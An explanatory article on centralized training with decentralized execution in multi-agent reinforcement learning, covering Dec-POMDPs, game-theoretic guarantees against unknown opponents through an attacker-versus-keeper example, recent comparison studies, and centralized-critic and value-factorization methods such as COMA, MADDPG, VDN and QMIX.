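# Centralized training with decentralized execution: learning a game centrally and playing it against unknown opponents

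## Training agents together and deploying them separately

Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) is a way of teaching several agents, such as robots or the players in a video game, to act in a shared environment. During training, the learner may use information or control that the agents will lack later, such as every agent's observations and choices, and sometimes the complete state of a simulator. After training, each agent acts separately on what it can observe. Researchers developed CTDE mainly for teams with a common goal, but it is also used in games against opponents. In those games the learner controls both sides during training and only one side afterwards, which leaves open the harder question of how much a centrally learned game can guarantee against an opponent whose behaviour is unknown.

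### Acting on partial information

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, the state of the environment changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The aim is a high total reward over time, so an action that brings no reward now can still be right if it leads to a good position later. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats it as a framework for making sequential decisions under uncertainty and with delayed consequences.

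The agent learns a policy, or strategy, which is a rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, based on what it has observed. When several agents share an environment, the result depends on the joint action, which is the combination of all agents' actions at one moment. If two robots push a box, where the box goes depends on both pushes. Each robot also has only its own sensors. The same camera image can result from different past events, so a policy usually has to use the agent's earlier observations and actions as well as its latest observation.

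The standard model of this situation is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). In it a team of agents receives one shared reward. All agents act at the same time, each on its own history, and each then receives its own observation. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines the model as a tuple, which with Ω for the observations reads ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

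- I is the set of n agents, and S is the set of states, with a probability distribution over the starting state.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions of agent i, and a = (a₁, …, aₙ) is a joint action.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that joint action a moves the environment from state s to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward to the whole team.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, and O(a, s′, o) is the probability of the joint observation o when joint action a has led to s′.
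- H is the number of steps, and γ, between 0 and 1, is a discount on later rewards.

Write hᵢ for the history of agent i, its past actions and observations. A policy for that agent is πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), the probability of each action given the history. A solution consists of one such policy per agent, chosen together to maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards. The probability of a joint action is then a product:

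π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

This product expresses decentralized execution, since no factor contains another agent's history.

If every agent could see the full state, deploying the agents separately would not reduce their performance. A planner could compute one policy from states to joint actions and give each agent its own part. This method doesn't work when each agent must act on its own private history of observations. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2000, posted online in 2013), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved that the planning problem over a limited number of steps is complete for nondeterministic exponential time with two or more agents. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time.

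Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations. Over three steps, an agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories, which allows 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies per agent and 16,384 policy pairs. Over five steps, there are 31 histories and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs. Even a planner that knows the whole model has to search among these pairs, so central planning alone does not make the problem easy.

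### Three arrangements of training and execution

Researchers classify multi-agent reinforcement learning methods by the information available during training and execution. With centralized training and execution, a single policy receives all observations and sends every agent its action. This can give the best coordination, but it needs fast, reliable communication throughout execution, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives autonomous vehicles as a case where this approach fails, because a car can hardly exchange sensor and camera data with all surrounding cars in real time.

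With decentralized training and execution, each agent learns alone from its own observations. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of traders in a financial market, who do not know how others will act and see only part of their own effect on prices. The main difficulty is that each agent treats the others as part of its environment, so the environment keeps changing as the others learn.

CTDE trains agents centrally and runs them separately. In Amato's account, the central algorithm receives all agents' histories, actions and observations at each training step, along with the joint reward and possibly the true state. Each resulting policy takes only its own agent's local history as input. CTDE is the only one of the three arrangements that requires a separate training phase.

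### From team theory to deep learning

The idea is older than reinforcement learning. The economist Jacob Marschak wanted to study organizations scientifically, and in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) he began with a particularly simple form, the team. Roy Radner developed the mathematics with Marschak in a discussion paper that same year, *Team Decision Problems*, which appeared as a journal article in 1962. In *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) defines a team as a group whose members have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information.

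Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, poses a general problem that closely matches CTDE, which is to choose all agents' decision rules jointly in advance and let each agent apply its rule to the information it has. In Arrow's example, each manager holds one resource and knows only how much of that resource they have. Combining one unit of every resource makes one unit of a joint product worth 1, but each resource also has a less valuable separate use. With full information, every manager would contribute an amount equal to the scarcest supply. Arrow shows that without it, the best rule is for each manager to contribute everything up to a ceiling that is the same for all. If two managers have independent supplies, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the separate use is worth 0.25 a unit, Arrow's condition sets the ceiling at 0.5. Once someone has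 computed this ceiling, the managers can act without communicating.

Team problems of this sort involve a single round of decisions, and *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes them as a static simplification of decentralized Markov decision problems. Bernstein and colleagues introduced the sequential version, calling their subject "centralized planning for distributed agents". One of their motivating examples was two robots pushing a box, where each message takes time away from pushing. The 2002 journal version of their paper is the usual reference for the Dec-POMDP.

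Planners of that generation needed the full model, with every transition probability and reward, before they could start. Learning methods dropped this requirement, but at first they kept the agents under the same restrictions in training as in execution. Kraemer and Banerjee (2013), in *Rehearsal Based Multi-agent Reinforcment Learning of Decentralized Plans*, argued that this was often needlessly hard. They compared learning to a stage rehearsal, in which actors may use prompters and stop for feedback although the performance allows neither. In their algorithm an outside observer tells each learner the hidden state s and the other agents' latest actions a₋. The learner first estimates the value of joint actions as if the state were always visible. It then estimates Q(s, hᵢ, a), the value of joint action a given the state and the agent's own history, and at the same time learns how well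 that history predicts the hidden facts. Averaging over those predictions gives a value that the agent can use alone:

Q(hᵢ, aᵢ) = Σ P(s, a₋ | hᵢ) Q(s, hᵢ, a), summed over all s and a₋

The algorithm came close to the optimum on most of the existing benchmark problems. The journal version, *Multi-agent reinforcement learning as a rehearsal for decentralized planning* (Kraemer and Banerjee, 2016), added a proof that the algorithm converges in probability under certain conditions.

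Deep neural networks reached the field in the mid-2010s and made it practical to train a learner on large amounts of central information. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) reported that fully centralized and fully decentralized learners suffered from spurious rewards, which an agent did nothing to earn, and from what they called the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns to contribute and another does not. To address this, they split the estimated value for the whole team of agents into one part per agent. Other methods train each policy with a central critic, a learned estimate of future reward that the agents do not need at deployment.

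The term CTDE has become loose because it covers so many methods. Amato calls the idea "quite vague" and knows of no formal definition. The same remark appears in Amato (2024), *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. Amato uses the term broadly, for any central information or coordination that is available during learning but not during execution. This broad usage matters for games against opponents because it includes a learner that plays both sides.

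### Teammates and opponents

CTDE is useful when more information is available during training than during deployment. A simulator holds the complete state of its world, so a learner can easily be given every agent's view and action. Real robots can also have this extra information during training. Kraemer and Banerjee discuss two small robots that must turn to face each other, each of which can detect the other only through an infrared signal. In a laboratory, an overhead camera can report both headings. To provide the same information in use, a third robot with a camera would have to follow the pair around, which would take more coordination than the original task. Their other example is a team of rescue robots that spread out over a disaster area and crawl under rubble, where wireless contact becomes unreliable. Separate execution also helps where communication is possible but uses a lot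 of resources. *Decentralized MCTS via Learned Teammate Models* (2020) lists robustness and a lighter computational load among its benefits, and computer games, robot soccer, road intersections and warehouses among its uses.

In all the team examples, the agents that trained together also work together afterwards. The designer chooses and installs the whole joint policy, so if the simulator is accurate, a score from training applies to the team that will run.

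A program for robot soccer or a board game has to train before it meets its opponents, usually without access to them. The designer can use self-play, in which the learner supplies the strategies of all players. At deployment somebody else chooses the opponent's strategy, so a high score against the simulated opponent may be a poor guide to performance against a real one. The Dec-POMDP cannot represent an opponent as one of its agents, because they all share one reward. Amato accordingly writes that CTDE fits most naturally with cooperation, but that it may apply in competitive settings, depending on what the learner can observe.

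Central training can still teach a learner the game parameters, which do not depend on the opponent. These are the payoffs and, if the game has states, the probabilities of moving between them. A learner that controls both sides can estimate them by trying every pair of actions. Game theory then shows how to calculate, from these parameters alone, exactly what a player can guarantee.

### The attacker and the keeper

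Consider an attacker who runs at goal with only the keeper to beat. The attacker chooses between a low shot and a lob. At the same moment the keeper chooses between staying on the line and coming out. The chances of a goal form a payoff matrix, a table of one player's expected payoff for every pair of actions:

| | Keeper stays | Keeper comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Low shot | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Lob | 0 | 1 |

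The attacker's payoff is the chance of a goal and the keeper's is the chance of no goal, so the two payoffs always add up to 1. Subtracting one half from each payoff makes the game zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A low shot against a keeper who stays is then worth 0.25 to the attacker and −0.25 to the keeper. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which strategies either player prefers, so the table can show the original scoring chances.

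An attacker who always shoots low scores with chance 0.25 against a keeper who always comes out. An attacker who always lobs never scores against a keeper who stays. A mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, does better. Suppose the attacker shoots low with probability p:

- against a keeper who stays, the scoring chance is 0.75p;
- against a keeper who comes out, it is 0.25p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.75p.

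The first expression rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they meet, at p = 2/3, where both equal 1/2. Shooting low with probability 2/3 is therefore the attacker's maximin strategy, the one with the highest worst-case expected payoff. It guarantees an expected payoff of at least 1/2 even if the keeper knows the probabilities, as long as the keeper cannot tell which shot is coming.

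A keeper who stays half the time concedes a goal with probability 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 1/2 to the low shot and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 1/2 to the lob. The attacker can therefore guarantee a scoring probability of 1/2, and the keeper can prevent a higher one. This number is the value of the game, the expected payoff that a maximin strategy guarantees in a two-player zero-sum game. The two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

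The maximin strategy guarantees the attacker a scoring chance of 1/2, but the attacker gains nothing when the keeper plays badly, because the chance is the same whether the keeper stays, comes out or mixes the two. If a keeper comes out seven times in ten, a low shot scores with chance 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.4 and a lob with chance 0.7. The best response, meaning the strategy that earns most against a given opponent strategy, is then to lob every time, which raises the chance of scoring by 0.2 over the maximin strategy.

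That gain depends on the keeper's habit. Exploitability measures the risk as the amount by which a strategy's worst-case payoff falls below the value of the game. The maximin strategy has exploitability 0. An attacker who chooses each shot with probability 0.5 has a worst-case payoff of 0.375, so that strategy's exploitability is 0.125. Always shooting low has exploitability 0.25. Always lobbing has exploitability 0.5, the highest possible in this game, because a keeper who expects the lob can stay on the line and concede nothing.

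## Deciding whether to train centrally

A designer choosing among the three arrangements usually starts by asking whether there is a simulator or a set of joint records, whether a single learner can control all the players during training, and whether the agents will be able to communicate reliably once they are in use. Joint records are logs that hold every agent's observations and actions side by side, and they are the fallback when there is no simulator.

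A simulator usually provides both data and control, which favours central training. Joint records without a simulator also allow central training, but they cover only the joint actions that somebody tried. If each agent's data stay with that agent, the agents must learn separately. *A Case for Decentralized Model-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Niedziółka-Domański, 2026) gives the example of robots that train in the real world with no communication channel and only their own sensors.

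A learner may have records of an opponent's play without being able to control the opponent. For example, a football club can film a rival keeper but cannot tell that keeper what to do. The film shows what the keeper did against each shot, so the club can estimate the payoffs for those pairs of actions. If the keeper never comes out, the film has no data for the half of the payoff matrix in which the keeper does. The club can get that data from a practice keeper who follows instructions, or from a simulated one.

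If a few trained agents on the same side have a reliable communication link, one policy can direct them all at deployment. Otherwise, CTDE is the safer choice. In a game against an opponent, no controller can direct both sides at deployment, although players on the same side may still share one.

| Joint data or joint control in training | Communication in use | Arrangement favoured |
|---|---|---|
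| Available | Reliable, with few agents | Centralized training and execution |
| Available | Unreliable, or the other player is an opponent | CTDE |
| Not available | Either | Decentralized training and execution |

A designer with a good simulator could still let each agent learn separately, which is simpler to program. Two problems make this risky.

### Other learners make old data misleading

Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera (2026), in *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation*, give a formula for the changing environment that a separate learner faces. Write a₋ᵢ for the actions of all agents except agent i, and oⱼ for what agent j observes. The probability that agent i's action leads from state s to state s′ is then

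Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × Π πⱼ(aⱼ | oⱼ),

where the sum runs over all a₋ᵢ and the product over all other agents j. The first factor describes the environment and stays fixed. The product contains the other agents' policies, which change whenever those agents learn. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity.

Suppose an attacker takes 100 lobs against a keeper who stays on the line half the time, and 100 more after the keeper has learned to stay 80% of the time. The attacker can expect 50 goals from the first 100 lobs and 20 from the second. The overall average is 0.35 goals per lob, which is too low for the keeper's old strategy and too high for the new one. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) point out in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* that one agent's exploratory actions also disturb the signals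 from which the others learn.

A central learner would have recorded the keeper's action with each lob. It could split the same 200 attempts into about 130 against a keeper who stayed, none of which scored, and about 70 against a keeper who came out, all of which scored. These results would still hold if the keeper's habits changed, because the payoffs don't depend on them.

### A separate learner confuses the game with the opponent

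The other problem remains even if the keeper never changes. An attacker who sees only goals and misses learns how often each shot scores against that keeper, but not the game's payoffs. If the keeper stays half the time, both shots appear to be worth 0.5. If the keeper stays 80% of the time, the low shot appears to be worth 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65 and the lob 0.2.

*Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that if both players' policies are fixed, the estimates a player forms by averaging its own payoffs converge to the payoff matrix multiplied by the opponent's policy. More data make the estimates more precise but do not separate the payoff matrix from the opponent's policy.

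The values 0.5 and 0.5 also fit a different game, in which every shot scores half the time whatever the keeper does. Always lobbing would be perfectly safe in that game, but it is the most exploitable strategy in the real one. Judging by the values 0.65 and 0.2, the attacker should always shoot low, but a new keeper who always comes out would then hold the attacker to 0.25.

An attacker who knew how often each keeper stayed could recover the payoffs. Let x be the value of the low shot against a keeper who stays and y its value against one who comes out. The equations for the two keepers are 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.65, so x = 0.75 and y = 0.25. But the attacker can learn those frequencies only by observing the keeper, which a separate learner cannot do.

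The same confusion arises between teammates. Bhustali and colleagues use a standard test, the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose among three actions and receive a common reward. The best pair of actions pays 11. Depending on what the partner does, one agent's action in that pair pays 11, −30 or 0, while another of its actions pays 0, 6 or 5. If the partner is still choosing at random, the action in the best pair averages about −6.3 and the other about 3.7, so the agent abandons the action it needs for the best result. The two methods that learned values or probabilities for whole joint actions found the best pair consistently. Methods whose agents chose separately, including several that trained centrally, mostly settled for 7 or less. Central information therefore doesn't solve the problem unless the learner uses it to compare joint actions.

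### The costs of central training

Joint actions are hard to compare because their number grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and trying each one a hundred times would take ten million plays. Two opponents with ten actions each have only 100, so this is mainly a problem for large teams. The number of states can grow in the same way. In the maintenance problems that Bhustali and colleagues study, each component has three possible conditions and three possible actions. Four components therefore have 81 joint states and 81 joint actions, and ten would have 59,049 of each. Their planning program could compute a near-optimal central solution for systems of at most four components.

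CTDE avoids part of this problem because no policy has to list every joint action. But Niedziółka-Domański notes that CTDE methods can still scale badly when the learner represents the global state by joining all the agents' observations.

Central training also requires participants to share data. In a local energy market, homes and businesses trade electricity from their own panels and batteries. A central learner would need their battery levels, consumption and private costs. Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera (2026), in *MARLEM*, object to central control because of privacy, cybersecurity and the risk that one failure stops the whole system. The last objection applies to a controller that runs the market, whereas CTDE uses the central learner only during training. Participants would still have to disclose their data for that training.

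### What separate learners can achieve in theory

Separate learning also has mathematical guarantees. In the method that Chen and colleagues analyse, two players repeatedly play a zero-sum game and each sees only its own payoffs. Each player estimates the payoff from each of its actions. After every round, it shifts its policy a little towards a smoothed best response, which favours actions with higher estimated payoffs but keeps some probability on the rest. The policies change more slowly than the estimates, which directly addresses non-stationarity because each opponent looks almost fixed while the estimates catch up.

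Chen and colleagues measure success by the Nash gap, the total the two players could gain if each switched to a best response. With a small amount of deliberate random play, the expected gap falls to ε within on the order of 1/ε⁸ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving ε multiplies this bound by 256. Without the random play, their bound grows exponentially in 1/ε, because the players may almost stop trying some actions.

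The exponent 8 comes from an upper bound on the number of rounds one algorithm needs. The algorithm may need far fewer, so the bound does not show that separate learning is slow. Only a lower bound that held for every separate learner could show that separation itself slows learning. Chen and colleagues also cite other payoff-based methods with bounds of order 1/ε⁵ and 1/ε⁴.

Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, obtain much better rates. Their learners are uncoupled, meaning that neither player needs to know the other's strategy or see its actions. Both run Tsallis-INF, an algorithm designed for a single player choosing among options with unknown payoffs. The measure here is regret, which compares the player's earnings with what the best fixed strategy would have earned against the same opponent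 play. After T rounds, the regret of each player is at most of order

c₁ log T + √(c₂T),

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the game. If each player averages its strategies over all rounds, the Nash gap of the averages equals the sum of the two regrets divided by T. It therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, and a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. For ε = 0.1, leaving out constants, that is 100 rounds, where 1/ε⁸ would be 100 million. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Chen and colleagues bound the gap of the final strategies and the faster rate is for averages. A designer who only wants a good strategy to deploy can use the average.

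The improvement is largest when the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomizes in it. Then c₂ is zero and regret grows only with log T. Ito and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm with reasonable performance across all games can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if it controls both players. Central control may still identify the equilibrium in fewer rounds. If the players have m and n actions, Tsallis-INF needs at most about √max(m, n) times as many rounds as the best central method, or 16 times as many when each player has 256 actions. It is not known whether uncoupled learners can close that gap. These refinements help little in the attacker and keeper game, since both players have to mix both of their actions.

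Tsallis-INF also keeps a guarantee if the opponent stops cooperating with the learning process. Against arbitrary play, a player with m actions has regret of at most order √(mT) over T rounds. The best fixed strategy would have earned at least as much as the maximin strategy, which earns at least the value of the game. The player's expected average payoff therefore falls short of that value by at most order √(m/T). Over enough shots, an attacker using this algorithm would score at a rate of at least nearly 1/2 against any keeper, without ever learning the payoff matrix. The guarantee is weak for the first few shots, which may be the only ones a real attacker gets.

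Neither player in these methods learns the payoff matrix, which a designer needs to calculate how exploitable a strategy is or to work out a new one when a payoff changes. A designer who runs both learners in one simulator has little reason not to record both actions, since doing so takes almost no extra work. The results matter most when the players belong to different owners and nobody can keep a joint record.

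### Comparisons from 2026

Three studies from 2026 compare the arrangements on practical tasks. All three reward the agents for good joint results, so they test how much separation hurts performance within a team.

Bhustali and colleagues tested nine algorithms on maintaining a system with four deteriorating components. At each step, the agent in charge of a component can inspect it, repair it or do nothing. The system works as long as at least k components work, so it needs all four when k = 4 (a series system) and only one when k = 1 (a parallel system). They trained each algorithm ten times and compared its best policy with a near-optimal central plan. The table gives expected costs, so lower is better.

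| Method | Series system | Parallel system |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal central plan | 747.54 | 50.41 |
| Centralized training and execution, joint actions (2 algorithms) | 749.90 to 750.20 | 50.81 to 50.89 |
| Centralized training and execution, actions chosen separately (1) | 749.57 | 53.83 |
| CTDE (4) | 746.64 to 748.78 | 53.58 to 58.18 |
| Decentralized training and execution (2) | 749.16 to 756.81 | 54.75 to 57.90 |
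| Best fixed inspection and repair rule | 913.03 | 70.19 |

The one CTDE cost range that starts below the central plan's cost does so because of sampling error. Averaged over the seven algorithms that choose each component's action separately, the excess cost rises from 0.3% in the series system to 10.3% in the parallel one, because redundancy requires the agents to agree. When every component is essential, each agent can just maintain its own component. In the parallel system, the best plan maintains two components and lets the other two fail, so the agents have to settle which two to maintain.

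Most of this loss seems to come from choosing actions separately. One algorithm gives its agents all the information even during execution, and it still costs 6.8% more than the central plan in the parallel system. The ranges for CTDE and fully separate learning overlap almost completely. In some pairs of otherwise similar algorithms, the centrally trained one had a lower cost, but in the system that needs two working components, one separate learner did slightly better than its centrally trained counterpart.

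Salazar-Peña and colleagues found larger differences in a simulated energy market. Eight participants, including a hospital, a shopping mall and a solar farm, traded electricity hourly over a day. The researchers combined each of the three arrangements with three learning algorithms. PPO limits how far a policy can move in one update. APPO is a version of PPO that gathers experience in parallel and corrects for data from slightly older policies. SAC encourages exploration by adding a bonus for acting unpredictably. The mean rewards were as follows.

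| Algorithm | Centralized training and execution | CTDE | Decentralized training and execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,099.4 | 3,004.8 | 2,742.5 |
| APPO | 3,143.9 | 3,096.5 | 2,998.0 |
| SAC | 3,139.8 | 3,158.2 | 54.5 |

With APPO, separate learners came within 5% of full centralization. With SAC, they lost almost all of their performance, even though SAC gave the best result in the table under CTDE. Salazar-Peña and colleagues suggest that when all the agents seek randomness at once and share no critic, none of them has anything stable to learn from. All nine combinations used the same random seed, so the differences of a few per cent might not appear again if the experiment were repeated, but the collapse of SAC with separate learners is much harder to attribute to chance.

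The separate learners in this market also had the help of public signals about the whole system, such as congestion and the balance of supply and demand, and each learner's reward depended partly on these signals. Comparing rewards alone also misses differences in behaviour. The market's energy balance varied less under separate learning with APPO (standard deviation 39.1 kWh) than under the best CTDE combination (93.5 kWh). But the separate learners relied more on imports from the main grid, and the average price was more than double that under central control.

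Training time depended at least as much on the algorithm as on how centralized the training was. In a shorter test with 34 agents, APPO took 149 minutes with separate learners and 159 with full centralization, while PPO took 460 minutes with separate learners. SAC took 23 minutes under CTDE.

Niedziółka-Domański tried to make separate learning more stable. Each agent trains a small neural network to predict the next state and reward for each of its actions, then chooses the action with the highest sum of predicted reward and estimated future value. When the other agents change their behaviour, the agent's policy shifts only as its predictions adjust, which should reduce the effect of non-stationarity. Niedziółka-Domański tested the method on Cooperative Navigation, in which agents spread out to cover a set of landmarks without colliding, and compared it with MADDPG, a well-known CTDE method,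 and with independent learners that had no predictive model.

With three agents, the new method overtook MADDPG during 200,000 training episodes, while the independent learners did not improve. With four agents, it performed about as well as MADDPG over a million episodes, and the independent learners again failed to improve. With eight agents, it again matched MADDPG after 300,000 episodes, though both might have improved with more training. These results are training curves from one fairly easy task, in which every agent sees the positions of all the others. Niedziółka-Domański also tried a pursuit game with limited views, but did not compare the method with another there, and acknowledges that the study does not measure stability directly.

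A model of this kind predicts what follows from the agent's own action, so its predictions depend on the other agents' current habits. This is harmless when teammates stay together, but an attacker who learned such a model against one keeper would use that keeper's habits to predict what a different keeper will do.

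## Training teammates who will act on their own observations

When teammates train together, central information can be used to improve policies that will have to run without it. Most CTDE methods do this in one of two ways. Some train each agent's policy with a centralized critic, which estimates future reward from what all the agents observe and do. Others learn the value of the team's joint action by combining one part per agent, and each agent then uses its own part to choose actions.

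A small team game shows how both approaches can fail. Two agents each choose action 1, 2 or 3 at the same time, and the table gives the team's payoff.

| | Partner takes 1 | Partner takes 2 | Partner takes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Action 2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 3 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The team gets its best result, 8, when both agents choose action 1. If only one of them does, the team loses 12. A planner with this table could tell both agents to choose action 1, and neither would need any information during play. Learning to choose it by trial and error is harder.

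### Centralized critics

Methods with a centralized critic train one policy per agent and one critic for the team. Write h for the joint history, which contains every agent's history hᵢ, and a for the joint action. In the basic version that Amato describes, each training step goes as follows:

1. Each agent i draws an action from its own policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ).
2. The environment returns a reward r and new observations, which extend the joint history to h′. The agents draw their next actions, a′.
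3. The critic's estimate Q(h, a) moves towards r + γQ(h′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step.
4. Each agent's policy moves in the direction Q(h, a) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ).

The term ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes the chosen action more likely. Multiplying it by Q(h, a) makes actions more likely in proportion to the team's estimated reward. On average, the update follows the policy gradient, the direction in which agent i's parameters raise the team's expected reward fastest:

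∇ᵢJ = E[Q(h, a) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)]

Only the critic uses the joint history and joint action. After training, the designer discards the critic and installs πᵢ on agent i. Because these separate policies are the ones that will run, the critic estimates their value rather than that of a central controller.

The agents randomize independently. This doesn't hurt a team with a shared reward, because such a team always has an optimal solution without randomness, but teammates who face an opponent may need to coordinate their random choices.

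The updates are noisy, so most methods subtract a baseline from Q(h, a). A baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own action leaves the expected update unchanged. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) uses the average value of the actions the agent might have taken instead, with the other agents' actions held fixed:

Aᵢ(h, a) = Q(h, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) Q(h, a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ), summed over all a′ᵢ

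The result, called an advantage, measures what agent i's choice contributed. Suppose both agents in the team game choose uniformly at random, and the critic has learned the payoff table exactly. If both take action 1, the baseline for each is (8 − 12 − 12)/3 ≈ −5.33, and the advantage is 13.33. If the partner takes action 2 or 3, the baseline is −4 and action 1 has an advantage of −8. The advantage of action 1 averages (13.33 − 8 − 8)/3 ≈ −0.89 over the partner's three equally likely actions, while actions 2 and 3 average about 0.44 each.

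As in the Climb Game, averaging over the partner's current choices leads both agents to avoid action 1, the action they need, even though the critic has the right value for every joint action. Action 1 is the better choice only if the partner takes it more than 3/8 of the time, but a partner who chooses at random takes it 1/3 of the time. Amato notes that methods of this kind converge to a local optimum under suitable assumptions. In this game, always choosing action 2 is a local optimum, with a payoff of 0.

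MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) handles continuous actions, such as how hard to push. Each agent's policy outputs a single action, and its critic estimates how the value would change if that action changed slightly. Training adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the estimated value. Each agent has its own centralized critic, trained on that agent's reward, so MADDPG also works for agents with opposing goals. For example, an attacker and a keeper could each learn with a critic that receives both players' actions. The original method can also train each agent with several versions of the other agents' policies to make the learned policies more robust.

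MAPPO combines a centralized critic with PPO's limit on how far a policy can move in one update. PPO divides an action's new probability by its old one and stops rewarding further change once this ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, if an action had probability 0.5 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.6 adds nothing to the objective. The agents can also share one policy network, which then learns from all their data.

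#### What the critic should receive

A simulator can give the critic the true state, and MADDPG and COMA made this popular. Amato argues that replacing the histories with the state is a mistake when agents see only part of their world. In a standard test problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agents can listen for it or open a door. Listening several times makes choosing a door safer. A critic that receives only the tiger's true position gives the same value before and after listening, so the policies get no credit for gathering information and learn to open a door at random.

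A critic that receives both the histories and the state avoids this bias, because averaging its values over the states that fit a history gives the correct value for that history. Amato reports that such critics often perform best. *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a navigation team with a critic of this kind, which combines the joint history with the positions of the agents and targets. The policies share the critic's input-processing layers and still use them at deployment, but the part that estimates value is used only in training.

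### Building the team's value from separate parts

Value factorization needs no separate policy network. Each agent has a function Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) that scores its own actions, and it takes the action with the highest score. In value-decomposition networks (VDN), the method of Sunehag and colleagues, the scores add up to the estimated value of the joint action:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

At each training step, the learner compares this sum with a target, r + γ Σ max Qᵢ(h′ᵢ, a′ᵢ), and adjusts all the scores to reduce the squared difference. Only the sum has to predict reward, so one agent's score has no meaning by itself. The largest sum always consists of the largest individual scores, so the learner can find it by maximizing each agent's score separately. For ten agents with five actions each, it compares 50 scores instead of 9,765,625 joint actions. At deployment, each agent chooses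 its actions using only its own Qᵢ.

QMIX replaces the sum with a neural network that mixes the scores. The network's weights cannot be negative, so raising one agent's score never lowers the joint value. The weights can depend on the true state, which lets an agent's score count for more in some situations than in others. The designer discards the mixing network after training, so the agents don't need the true state when they act.

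Both methods satisfy a condition called Individual-Global-Max (IGM), under which the agents' best local actions together form the best joint action:

argmax Q(h, a) = (argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ))

IGM makes separate execution consistent with the learned joint value, but that value can still be inaccurate. For example, a sum or a monotonic mixture of the agents' individual values cannot fit every payoff table.

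#### A sum that leads to the wrong action

Suppose VDN learns the team game from joint actions chosen uniformly at random. The best additive fit follows from averages. Action 1 earns −5.33 on average and each of the other actions −4, while the average over the whole table is −4.44. The fitted value of a joint action is the sum of the two agents' averages minus the overall average:

| | Partner takes 1 | Partner takes 2 or 3 |
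|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | −6.2 | −4.9 |
| Action 2 or 3 | −4.9 | −3.6 |

The best joint action gets the lowest fitted value. If the two agents split the total evenly, each agent's value is about −3.1 for action 1 and about −1.8 for actions 2 and 3. Each agent therefore takes action 2 or 3, and the team earns 0 instead of 8. More data of the same kind would not help, because this is the best possible fit using a sum. As with the centralized critic, action 1 gets the higher value only if the agents choose it more than 3/8 of the time during training.

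QMIX has more freedom but is still fragile here. With uniform sampling, the best monotonic fit ranks action 1 first for both agents. Its total squared error over the nine joint actions is 288, compared with 320 for a fit that ranks action 1 last. The second fit becomes the better one when each agent chooses action 1 less than about 32% of the time, so a small drift during training can make QMIX miss the best result.

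Weighted QMIX gives more weight to errors on joint actions that look better than the current choice. A weighting that recovers the optimal policy always exists, but the learner has to find it using its own estimates.

QTRAN stops requiring the sum to match the payoffs. It learns an unrestricted joint value Q alongside the individual scores, plus a correction V for the gap between them. Writing ã for the joint action that the agents' scores select, it trains the scores towards two conditions:

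- at ã, Σ Qᵢ − Q + V = 0;
- at every other joint action, Σ Qᵢ − Q + V ≥ 0.

In the team game, each agent can assign a value of 4 to action 1 and 0 to the others. The values for the best joint action sum to 8, which matches the payoff, so V = 0. If only one agent takes action 1, the sum is 4, far above the true payoff of −12, but the second condition allows overestimates. Both agents choose action 1 because it has the highest value for each of them. QTRAN imposes these conditions through extra terms in the training loss, so a trained network may satisfy them only approximately.

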